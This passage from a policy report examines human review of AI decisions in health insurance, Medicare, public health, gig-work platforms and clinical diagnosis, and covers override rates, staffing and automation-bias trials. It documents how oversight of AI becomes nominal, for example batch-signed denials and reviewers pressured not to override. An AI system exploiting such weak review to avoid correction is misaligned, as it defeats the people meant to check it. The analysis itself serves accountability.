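Insurers could fill part of this gap voluntarily, since the companies that handle claims for self-insured employers are often insurers themselves. In 2025 many insurers pledged that medical professionals would review refusals made on clinical grounds. Less than a year later, some chose not to sign an update to the pledge, according to Sausser and Rayasam (2026), in *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*.

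Connecticut acted as an employer when its comptroller, Sean Scanlon, announced rules on AI for the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan on 16 September 2026. *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans* (Udoma, 2026) gives their combined membership as more than 270,000. The state employee plan is self-insured (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2025), but ERISA doesn't stop the state from setting conditions on it because the law doesn't apply to plans that governments run for their own workers. *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that Scanlon also wants legislators to pass similar rules for all state-regulated plans. Those rules still wouldn't cover the plans of self-insured private employers.

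A separate Connecticut proposal covers the whole system's behaviour rather than individual refusals. It would require insurers to keep testing the AI they use in underwriting and claims, and to have a way to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*).

The federal government may also weaken state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, and the Trump administration has since asked Congress to override "cumbersome" ones. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that the order will weaken enforcement and push states towards rules that insurers can evade more easily. The order can't repeal a state law, and the administration says it wants to preserve general consumer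 protection laws, so it's unclear whether the insurance rules are at risk.

### Medicare and Medicaid

In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide coverage under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024 let these insurers use software to help with decisions, but each decision must be based on the individual patient's circumstances, and a health care professional must review any refusal based on medical necessity. For example, if a program predicts that a patient will need 14 days in a nursing home, the insurer can use the prediction for planning but can't stop paying on day 14 solely because of it. Insurers also can't use AI to change the coverage criteria over time.

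Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has rarely required prior authorization. In January 2026, the government expanded its use in six states through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Services Reduction (WISeR) Model. AI companies under contract review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software can approve a request, but only a licensed clinician can refuse one. Providers can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. If they skip prior authorization, the claim is reviewed before Medicare pays.

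WISeR's payment terms are harder to defend than its review rule. The companies that employ the reviewers receive a share of the spending they prevent, so they earn more when less treatment goes ahead. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality, which may limit the incentive to refuse treatment. Even so, it isn't obvious that a clinician employed by one of these companies would protect patients from wrongful refusals.

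Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes, has no rule specific to AI. Where private insurers run it, "an individual" with appropriate expertise must make any decision to refuse coverage, and MACPAC wants the government to confirm that software doesn't count as an individual. Federal rules contain no such requirement where states run Medicaid directly, and MACPAC recommends adding one. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that neither change would affect federal Medicaid spending. This is plausible because the insurers and states that MACPAC interviewed said they already use human reviewers for refusals.

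### The lawsuits over refusals

Patients have brought class actions against several insurers. The best known concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it stopped paying for care based on the program's estimates and against doctors' advice. UnitedHealth responded that the program helps staff plan care and doesn't decide coverage.

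In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. If the case depends on that promise, a victory for the families may not help people whose insurers promised less.

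The families' complaint also alleges that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, but it bases this on the more than 90% of appealed refusals that were reversed, which can't establish the error rate for all refusals. By the complaint's own estimate, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, or two out of every 1,000 refused. Those two probably have unusually strong cases or unusually determined relatives, so the other 998 refusals could be mostly right or mostly wrong. Someone would have to re-examine a random sample of them to find out.

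A lawsuit filed against Cigna in July 2023 concerns a program called PxDx, which checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is on a list that justifies the test or treatment. Cigna's doctors then signed refusals in batches, reportedly spending seconds on each. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. KFF Health News reports that Cigna's chief executive, David Cordani, has since told members of Congress that AI is "never used for a denial". Cigna says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool and not AI, so his statement may be accurate but of little use to patients. A state law that covers only AI might not apply to such a tool.

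The class actions were still moving through the courts in May 2026, according to KFF. The US Department of Labor got a quicker result against a large claims administrator, which it accused of refusing claims in bulk without judging whether each patient's care was necessary. The company settled by setting up a fund to compensate patients. The allegations, which didn't necessarily involve AI, rested on existing duties under ERISA. This suggests that federal law can sometimes protect people in self-insured plans even without a rule on AI.

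### Medical software that a clinician can check

For software that advises doctors, the possibility of human review can remove the need for government approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include some software. Since 2016, federal law has excluded software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic equipment, or similar patterns.
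- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition, the independent-review criterion, is that the software must be intended to let doctors review the basis for its recommendations themselves. To meet it, a program that recommends a drug should show the doctor which facts about the patient it used, how it reached the recommendation and what evidence supports it. The company doesn't have to prove that doctors actually check, and a busy doctor may accept the recommendation without opening the explanation.

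The EU AI Act has no such exemption for human involvement, but the American exclusion is narrow. A program that analyzes photographs of the retina is a device, however clear its explanations are, because it fails the first condition. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients also falls outside the exclusion, because no professional is there to check them.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA held that software offering one specific answer instead of a list of options went beyond supporting a decision. It was worried about automation bias, especially when doctors are short of time. The FDA relaxed this position in January 2026. If only one option is clinically appropriate, software can now recommend just that one, and the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules as long as the software meets the other conditions. For example, a patient's allergies and test results might leave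 only one suitable antibiotic. Under the old approach, a developer had a reason to add worse options to the list to avoid regulation.

The change makes the independent-review criterion more important, because a doctor who sees only one recommendation has no alternatives on the screen that might lead them to reconsider it. Software for urgent decisions still doesn't qualify, since the doctor may not have time to check its reasoning. The FDA could reverse the change without a new law, because it is only an enforcement policy.

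Some states regulate the professional instead of the software. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any therapy treatment plan that AI generates. Silverboard and colleagues report that Maine's stricter 2026 law bars mental health professionals from using AI for any treatment decisions. Delaware has prohibited AI from holding a licence as a doctor or nurse. Without such a ban, a licensed AI could satisfy the many review laws that require a "licensed" professional. Utah, by contrast, has a pilot in which AI renews some routine prescriptions by itself.

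### What public health agencies ask for

Public health agencies also make decisions about individuals, such as who must isolate, who gets a follow-up call and who is eligible for a service. The federal memo M-25-21 lists some health uses of AI as presumed high-impact, but it doesn't bind state or county health departments, so they write their own policies.

The Ashland County Health Department in rural Ohio has one of the more detailed review rules, in effect since July 2026. Staff may not use AI to determine quarantine, isolation, eligibility for services, inspection results or penalties unless the department's leadership and lawyers have expressly authorised it. Even then, a qualified person must keep final authority. Reviewers need enough knowledge of the subject to judge the output and enough authority to reject it. For significant uses of AI, staff record the tool, the reviewer, the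 checks they made and any major changes or overrides.

Under the policy, a supervisor can approve low-risk uses, such as drafting an agenda. An AI governance committee approves moderate-risk uses, such as analysing a programme, and the leadership team approves high-risk uses, such as clinical support or enforcement. If something goes seriously wrong, staff must tell their supervisor and the leadership team immediately and the health commissioner within one business day, and the department can suspend the tool.

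This is a real escalation route, which many policies lack, but it isn't independent of the commissioner, who appoints the committee, sits on it and has the final say over its recommendations. That's hard to avoid in a small department, but it means nobody outside the chain of command has to look at a failure. The committee meets at least once a quarter to review incidents and risks, but the policy sets no numerical limit on errors for deciding when a tool has become too unreliable to keep.

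Broader frameworks tend to be less specific. The Pan American Health Organization, the World Health Organization's regional office for the Americas, includes human control among its eight principles for AI in public health and calls for formal processes to review automated decisions. Each country decides who the reviewer is and when a case should go to them. Under Western Australia's government-wide framework, agencies assess their own AI projects and send riskier ones to an advisory board. The board provides a way to review projects, but a patient with a worrying result still depends on whatever process the agency running the project has set up.

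| Source | Names a reviewer | Sets a numerical error limit | Gives an escalation route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashland County | Yes, with required knowledge and authority | No | Yes, for proposed uses and incidents |
| Illinois therapy law | Yes, a licensed professional | No | No |
| Pan American Health Organization | No, only a principle of human review | No | No |
| Western Australia | An advisory board, for projects | No | Yes, for riskier projects |

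### Decisions about populations

Health departments also use software for analysis that does not identify individuals, such as forecasting where an infection will spread so they can send vaccines or test kits there. Unlike an isolation order, a forecast has no individual's file for a reviewer to open.

Suppose software divides test kits between two towns according to last month's clinic visits. If people in the poorer town rarely see a doctor, the software will underestimate infections there and send too few kits. Someone who is ill then goes without a test, but they receive no refusal that they could appeal.

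Policies that focus on personal data can miss unfairness in how test kits are allocated. Ashland's initial list of approved uses includes analysing data without names and helping to report trends. Removing names protects privacy but doesn't make the allocation fairer. The department requires staff to review AI output for bias, and a reviewer could catch the problem by comparing the two towns, but not just by reading the forecast carefully.

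KFF cites a real example of such an error. Some algorithms used the cost of patients' past health care to estimate how much care they needed. Black patients often had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the algorithms greatly underestimated their needs compared with those of white patients. In the best-known study, from 2019, correcting the bias would have raised the Black share of patients automatically selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%. A doctor reading one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing the bias, which the researchers found by comparing how ill Black and white patients with the same scores were.

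A population analysis can also turn into decisions about individuals without anyone announcing it. If software ranks 300 people who were exposed to an infection and staff have time to phone 100, the ranking determines who gets a call. Staff may correct many mistakes among the 100 they phone, but they'll learn nothing about the other 200 unless they also phone a few people from the bottom of the list.

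## What counts as a real review

Most of the laws described so far require a person to review certain decisions, but few define a review precisely enough for an outsider to check whether one took place. A clerk's signature on a benefits file doesn't show whether the clerk studied it for 20 minutes or never opened it. For the review to be real, the clerk needs the authority to change the result, the competence to do the task unaided, access to the evidence as well as the score, enough time, and freedom from penalties for disagreeing.

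### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam appeal court dismissed Uber's human review as symbolic, although the documented process looked thorough. Software flagged possible fraud, a specialist team investigated under internal protocols, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the lower court had called this "meaningful human intervention".

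The appeal court wanted evidence that the team's work made a difference. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, nobody had spoken to the drivers. The court had no examples or figures showing that the team contacted blocked drivers and used the conversations to decide whether to make the blocks permanent. A list of drivers the software had flagged but the team had cleared would have been much better evidence than a description of the procedure.

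The court ruled on Uber and its competitor Ola Cabs in three linked judgments. It also treated ride assignment, pricing, driver ratings and fraud probability scores as automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. The lower court in Ola's case had found in 2021 that the company deducted money from a driver's earnings with no human involved, as UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported.

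These findings mattered because the drivers wanted to know how the algorithms worked. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the rulings, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Under the court's reading, a company with a real reviewer doesn't have to give the driver this explanation, even if the algorithm was crucial to the decision. That gives companies another reason to claim that a person was involved.

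The Dutch data protection authority has separately fined Uber nearly €825 million. CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, reports in *Automated decisions* that some deactivations over suspected fraud or low customer ratings involved no human. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions and deactivations*.

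### Authority, competence and evidence

A reviewer may lack real authority because they can change a result only slightly. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on US public benefits, distinguishes staff who can overrule an algorithm's assessment of someone's care from staff who can only adjust it by a certain margin. Suppose an algorithm cuts a disabled person's home care from 40 hours a week to 20, and the reviewer can adjust the figure by at most 10%. A reviewer who disagrees completely can still get the person only 22 hours. Auditors would be able to detect the limit from the software's permission settings or from an override log in which no change is larger than 10%. They should also look for changes that a supervisor later reversed.

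A reviewer who can't do the task without the AI has nothing to compare its answer with. Under some of the insurance laws, a medical licence is enough, so refusals of heart surgery could be reviewed by a dermatologist who may know little about the surgery. Reviewers can also lose their skills, and Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. Because a list of qualifications won't reveal either problem, an auditor could compare each reviewer's specialty with the cases they signed, and look at how reviewers score on cases they decide without seeing the AI's answer.

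Access to the evidence means access to the scan, the medical record or the applicant's letter. A clerk who sees only a fraud score of 87 out of 100 can only check that 87 is above the threshold. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe a version of this problem in US benefit appeals, where hearing officers often defer to the algorithm or have no way to reach a different decision because the AI has displaced the other criteria. Access logs can record which documents a reviewer opened before signing. They can't prove that the reviewer read a document, but a record that it was never opened is strong evidence that the reviewer didn't.

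### Penalties for disagreeing

Managers can discourage disagreement without forbidding it. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the nH Predict program, had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's estimate. Staff who departed from the target risked discipline, so even an employee with full authority to extend a stay could have good reason not to.

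The penalty for overriding the AI can be as small as an extra form. Disagreeing takes longer than agreeing if it requires a page of justification instead of one click. Written reasons help developers find faults, so it would be better to keep the form and also require reasons for a random sample of agreements. Auditors can look for penalties in performance targets, bonus rules, disciplinary files and the override screen.

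### The staffing sum

An organisation can't give each case enough time without enough reviewers, and the number it needs is easy to calculate:

$$\text{reviewers needed} = \frac{\text{cases per day} \times \text{minutes per case}}{\text{minutes each reviewer has per day}}$$

Suppose the benefits office produces 600 refusals a day, a proper review takes 12 minutes, and each clerk can spend six hours a day on reviews. The office needs 20 clerks. If it has four, they have only 2.4 minutes per case, even if the policy requires a proper review. The 12-minute figure should come from timing competent people who decide a sample of cases carefully. If the office uses its own past review times instead, and those reviews were nominal, it will underestimate how many clerks it needs.

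An average also hides the extra time that disagreement takes. At 12 minutes per case, each clerk gets a quota of 30 cases a day. Say agreeing takes 10 minutes and overriding takes 30. A clerk who overrides three of the 30 finishes in exactly six hours. If six cases need overriding, the same quota takes seven hours, so the clerk has to work late, miss the target or let some errors through. The quota therefore puts the most pressure on reviewers when the system is making the most mistakes.

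Reports about the insurer Cigna describe a far larger shortage of time. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used the PxDx program to refuse more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 104 doctors working six hours a day for 40 working days.

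Cigna has defended PxDx as a way to speed up payment for common, relatively cheap tests. But nobody can open a patient's file and consider it in 1.2 seconds. Perhaps many of these refusals were still correct, since checking a code against a list doesn't take much medical judgement. If so, the doctor's signature adds nothing, and it would be more honest to call the refusals automated.

An organisation that can't afford enough reviewers can send them fewer cases or admit that it isn't reviewing every decision. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) accepts review of a sample as sufficient for repetitive work such as reading text from scanned pages. Sampling is a sensible way to check scanned text, but if an organisation samples benefit refusals, people whose cases fall outside the sample get no review.

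### Conditions from research

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) sets four conditions for someone who oversees an AI system. The person must have enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to knowledge about the situation, control over their own actions, and intentions that fit the role.

Causal power covers authority and the practical means to use it. Access to knowledge covers the evidence and the ability to understand it. The other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, concern the reviewer's state of mind. An exhausted reviewer may lack self-control, and one who only wants to empty the queue lacks fitting intentions, even with plenty of time per case. Auditors can't inspect intentions directly, so they have good reason to inspect the quotas and bonuses that may influence them.

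The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in summer 2025. It builds on the four conditions and splits oversight into monitoring and intervening. Monitoring can fail at three points. Suppose a program trained on adult brain scans clears a child's scan. The radiologist must be able to see the patient's age and what the program was trained on, notice the mismatch, and understand that it makes the result unreliable. A warning on page 40 of a manual makes the information available but does little to help the radiologist notice the mismatch.

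Whether a reviewer intervenes depends on whether they have permission to act and whether acting is practical. A radiologist might have permission to switch off a faulty program but hesitate because the emergency department would then have no way to sort its scans.

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a well-documented process that prevents no harm doesn't count as effective. They describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. At the middle level, the person detects and corrects errors. At the highest, the person and the system together do better than either would alone. An insurer that promises "human oversight" could mean any of these.

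They also offer a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Uber's rule that two employees must agree could have had the same weakness. The trials showed that the template helps people spot gaps in a plan, but didn't measure whether using it reduced errors.

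### What the legal tests leave out

The table compares five legal tests with the conditions for a real review. A dash means that the test doesn't mention the condition.

| Test | Authority | Competence | Evidence | Time | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | The system must let people override, reverse or stop it | Understanding the system's abilities and limits | The output, with tools to interpret it | – | – |
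| AI Act, Article 26(2) | Required | Required, with training | – | Perhaps, under "necessary support" | – |
| EU data protection guidelines (2018) | Required | Required | All relevant data | – | – |
| California privacy rules | Required | Knowing how to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | – | – |
| Illinois bill HB 3567 | Required, including power to approve, deny or modify | Understanding the system, and training to use it | – | – | – |

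All five tests require the reviewer to have authority. None sets a minimum review time or protects a reviewer who disagrees, although the Cigna and naviHealth reports are about those two conditions. Several define competence as knowing the AI system rather than the task, so someone who knows every limitation of Scotland's eye-screening software could count as competent without being able to recognise a small bleed on a retina.

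The two AI Act articles apply to different organisations. Article 14(4) requires the provider to deliver a system that people can oversee, so a provider can comply fully and then sell the system to an insurer that assigns one person to 5,000 cases a day. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but leaves them free to organise their own resources. An inspector could argue that "support" includes enough colleagues, but the text gives no number to enforce. Companies often offer an organisational chart as proof, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The chart names the reviewer but doesn't show how many cases they have.

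Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. The logs may show what the AI recommended but not which documents the reviewer opened, because document access is often recorded in a separate case-management system.

Article 14(4) also requires the system to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider could add an on-screen warning, but that won't give a clerk with 2.4 minutes per case any more time.

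The Illinois definition comes from the *Meaningful Human Review of Artificial Intelligence Act*, as Representative Amy Briel introduced it in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2025. This text is a bill, so it isn't binding. It would bar state agencies from using automated systems without "continuous meaningful human review" in decisions about benefits or other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare. At least one person responsible for the review would have to sign the agency's impact assessment, which would make it harder to blame a reviewer who didn't know about the system's problems.

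Oregon's guidance relies more on personal responsibility. A review is complete when a responsible person confirms that the output is correct and appropriate, and is willing to stand behind it. An ordinary sign-off is often enough, and a review log is needed only "if deemed appropriate", though higher-risk uses have more detailed requirements. A sign-off alone may be fine for an internal memo, but for a refused benefit it would leave an auditor with only a signature, which someone who hadn't really reviewed the decision could also provide.

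### Standards still in preparation

Technical standards could turn these general duties into something an inspector can test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a system following the standard meets the AI Act requirements it covers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites the late preparation of standards as one reason compliance has been harder than expected.

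That presumption covers the requirements for the system, including Article 14, but not the deployer's staffing duty in Article 26. Even a finished standard would therefore leave open how many reviewers an insurer needs.

The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on separate guidance for human oversight, numbered 42105, which would recommend practices rather than require them. Organisations can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, but that standard covers how they manage AI in general and sets no minimum review time.

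A standard also has to specify what kind of proof is enough. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares checklists with experiments on the actual reviewers. Checklists are cheap but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. For example, a checklist can establish that an override button exists, but an inspector needs data on reviewers' decisions to learn whether they press it when they should.

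### Reading an override rate

The result that organisations can most easily produce is the override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers change. A rate near zero can mean an excellent system or an absent reviewer. A high rate isn't necessarily better, because reviewers can also change correct decisions. If $e$ is the AI's error rate, $c$ is the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and $w$ is the share of its correct decisions that they wrongly change, then

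$$\text{override rate} = e \times c + (1 - e) \times w$$

The right side has three unknowns, so the override rate alone isn't enough to determine any of them. Each of the three offices below made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and has an override rate of 1%.

| Office | AI errors | Errors corrected | Correct decisions wrongly changed | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
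| B | 200 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 10 | 110 |

Office A has a good system and perfect reviewers. Office B's reviewers miss 95% of the errors, and Office C would have done better without any review.

Someone has to measure the AI's error rate separately. One way is to take a random sample of all cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the AI, and have qualified people decide them again without seeing the AI's or the reviewer's answer. Planted cases with known answers can test the reviewers more directly.

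The override rate is much more informative once the error rate is known. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of decisions they change, so the catch rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. Suppose a check of 200 cases finds that the AI got 16 wrong, or 8%, while reviewers override 1% of its decisions. They are then catching at most an eighth of the errors. With a sample this small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%, but even at 5% they would be catching at most a fifth. If the override rate is higher than the error rate, some overrides must be mistakes.

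An average override rate can hide differences between reviewers. An office with a 4% override rate might have one clerk at 16% and three at zero. If the office assigns cases at random, differences that large are unlikely to come from the cases, so an auditor should look at the work of all four. Comparing override rates before and after a software update also helps. If the update doubles the system's errors and the override rate doesn't change, the reviewers probably aren't catching the new errors.

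## How well reviewers catch AI errors, and whether review should be required

Because reviewers also change some correct decisions, adding one can leave more errors than the AI made alone. With $e$ again for the AI's error rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $w$ for the rate of wrong overrides, review lowers the total only if

$$e \times c > (1 - e) \times w$$

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. A reviewer who reads every case catches 40% of the errors, which removes 200, but wrongly overturns 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 190. The review reduces the total number of errors by ten, from 500 to 490.

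If the AI improves and the reviewer doesn't, the same review starts to do harm, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil:

| AI's error rate | Errors without review | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| 5% | 500 | 490 |
| 1% | 100 | 258 |

At a 1% error rate, the reviewer would have to overturn fewer than about 0.4% of the correct decisions to reduce errors overall. Overriding less often would preserve more correct decisions, but it would usually lower the catch rate too.

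The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. For example, some American laws require a person to review insurance refusals. If 1% of 10,000 refusals were wrongful, this reviewer would reverse 40 wrongful refusals and 198 correct ones. That would increase the total number of errors, but it would still reduce harm if leaving a patient without necessary treatment is more than five times as harmful as paying for unnecessary treatment.

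Few studies measure all three rates. Most compare people who have AI advice with people who don't, which helps a hospital decide whether to give its doctors the AI. To learn whether a doctor should check the AI, the hospital also needs to know how well the AI performs by itself.

### How often people accept wrong advice

Experiments from before doctors had language models found that people often miss an AI's mistakes. In a 2023 crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans, both with and without an AI. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that automation bias caused 45.5% of the errors they made with the AI. This is a share of errors, not of all decisions, so it doesn't show that the AI did harm. If the AI had cut the group's errors from 200 to 100, automation bias could account for 45 of those 100 and patients would still be much better off.

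A mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows the catch rate more clearly. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated only 19.8% correctly when it was wrong. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not the quality of any real product.

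Reviewers can also disagree with an AI often and still fail to catch its errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI designed to be fair. Both groups followed the advice in 55% of cases. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the research, concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

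The participants often rejected the AI's advice, but no more often when the AI was biased. If a reviewer overrides right and wrong recommendations equally often, then $c = w$, and review helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time ($e > 1/2$). The experiment doesn't measure $c$ and $w$ directly, since a biased AI can still recommend the best applicant in many cases. But the choice of AI made more difference than the person checking it. The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions, though not bias by nationality. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and a better screen wouldn't change that.

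### Doctors with language models

A language model gives its advice in fluent prose, which may make a mistake harder to notice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each diagnosed up to six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. About 70% of each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

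After statistical adjustment, the gap averaged 14 points across all six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the sound suggestions in the other cases helped both groups equally, the loss on the three cases with errors was about 28 points.

Planting errors is a good way to measure deference, but it can't show whether a doctor improves on the AI, because the researchers choose how many errors to plant. Trials that use the AI's real answers can show this. The first well-known one, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), tested 50 doctors on written cases, with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that access to the model made almost no difference to the doctors' scores, yet the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

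One possible explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to use the model well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case itself, then listed where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. They tested it with 70 American doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors on skin disease questions. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer from an AI called CORA, with passages from the sources it cited, and could change their own answer.

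| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

In all three trials, the AI alone scored highest. In the second, its lead over the doctors using it was small enough to be due to chance, so the trial doesn't establish that the doctors made the results worse, though there is no sign that they improved them.

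The dermatology trial's published results are detailed enough to calculate all three rates. CORA was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of those, a catch rate of 34%. CORA was right in the other 644, and the doctors ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of those, or 10%. In total, the doctors made 128 errors, while CORA alone would have made 92. To do no worse than CORA alone, the doctors could have ended up with a wrong answer in at most 31 of the decisions CORA got right.

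In 61 of those 67 cases, the doctor had given a wrong answer before seeing CORA's and didn't switch to the right one. Doctors who saw CORA's answers first might have accepted more of the correct ones, but probably more of the wrong ones too.

Newer models haven't changed the pattern so far. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American generalist doctors wrote treatment plans for cases adapted from real requests for a specialist's advice. Doctors who could chat with GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but scored below the leading models alone. *RareLens* (2026) reports the same ordering for rare diseases.

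The chat transcripts help explain the gap. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it on average, and they left many of its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had added every suggestion, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors' and the AI's, which shows that each covered things the other had missed. This is an argument for merging the two plans rather than having one side approve the other's, because a doctor who accepts every suggestion isn't reviewing them.

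Wu and colleagues also found that more than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. Omissions are particularly hard to catch in review because a doctor can check every item in a plan against the patient's record, but has to think of a missing test unprompted.

### What a reviewer can add

The largest summary of human and AI teams is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which combined 106 experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the meta-analysis's results as Hedges' g, a difference measured in standard deviations. People working with AI scored 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the team scored 0.46 better than people alone, but where the AI was better, the team scored 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

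The experiments are old, and many had nothing to do with medicine. But the result makes sense, since a more accurate AI leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors using AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the result depends on accuracy, on how much the person's evidence overlaps with the AI's, and on how much weight the person gives to each source of evidence. Someone who combined the evidence perfectly would never do worse than the AI, and would do better whenever they knew something the AI didn't. A nurse who has just seen a patient struggle to breathe may therefore add more than a clerk who reads the same file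 as the software.

In practice, people give AI advice too much weight in some cases and too little in others. In the same work, AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points even though they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual doctors corrected only 35% to 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing an AI's different suggestion. Doctors who accept too many wrong AI answers (automation bias) can also reject too many right ones, as in the dermatology trial.

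Some studies find that reviewers help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined court rulings against people who hadn't responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers check these rulings against a list of legal requirements. Those who had AI assistance caught most of the AI's mistakes and generally did better than either the AI alone or unassisted reviewers.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes a heart disease trial in which nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients with and without a language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented facts. The cardiologists usually spotted these and made fewer errors overall with the model than without it. The trial didn't test the model alone, so it can't show whether the cardiologists improved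 on the model's own assessments.

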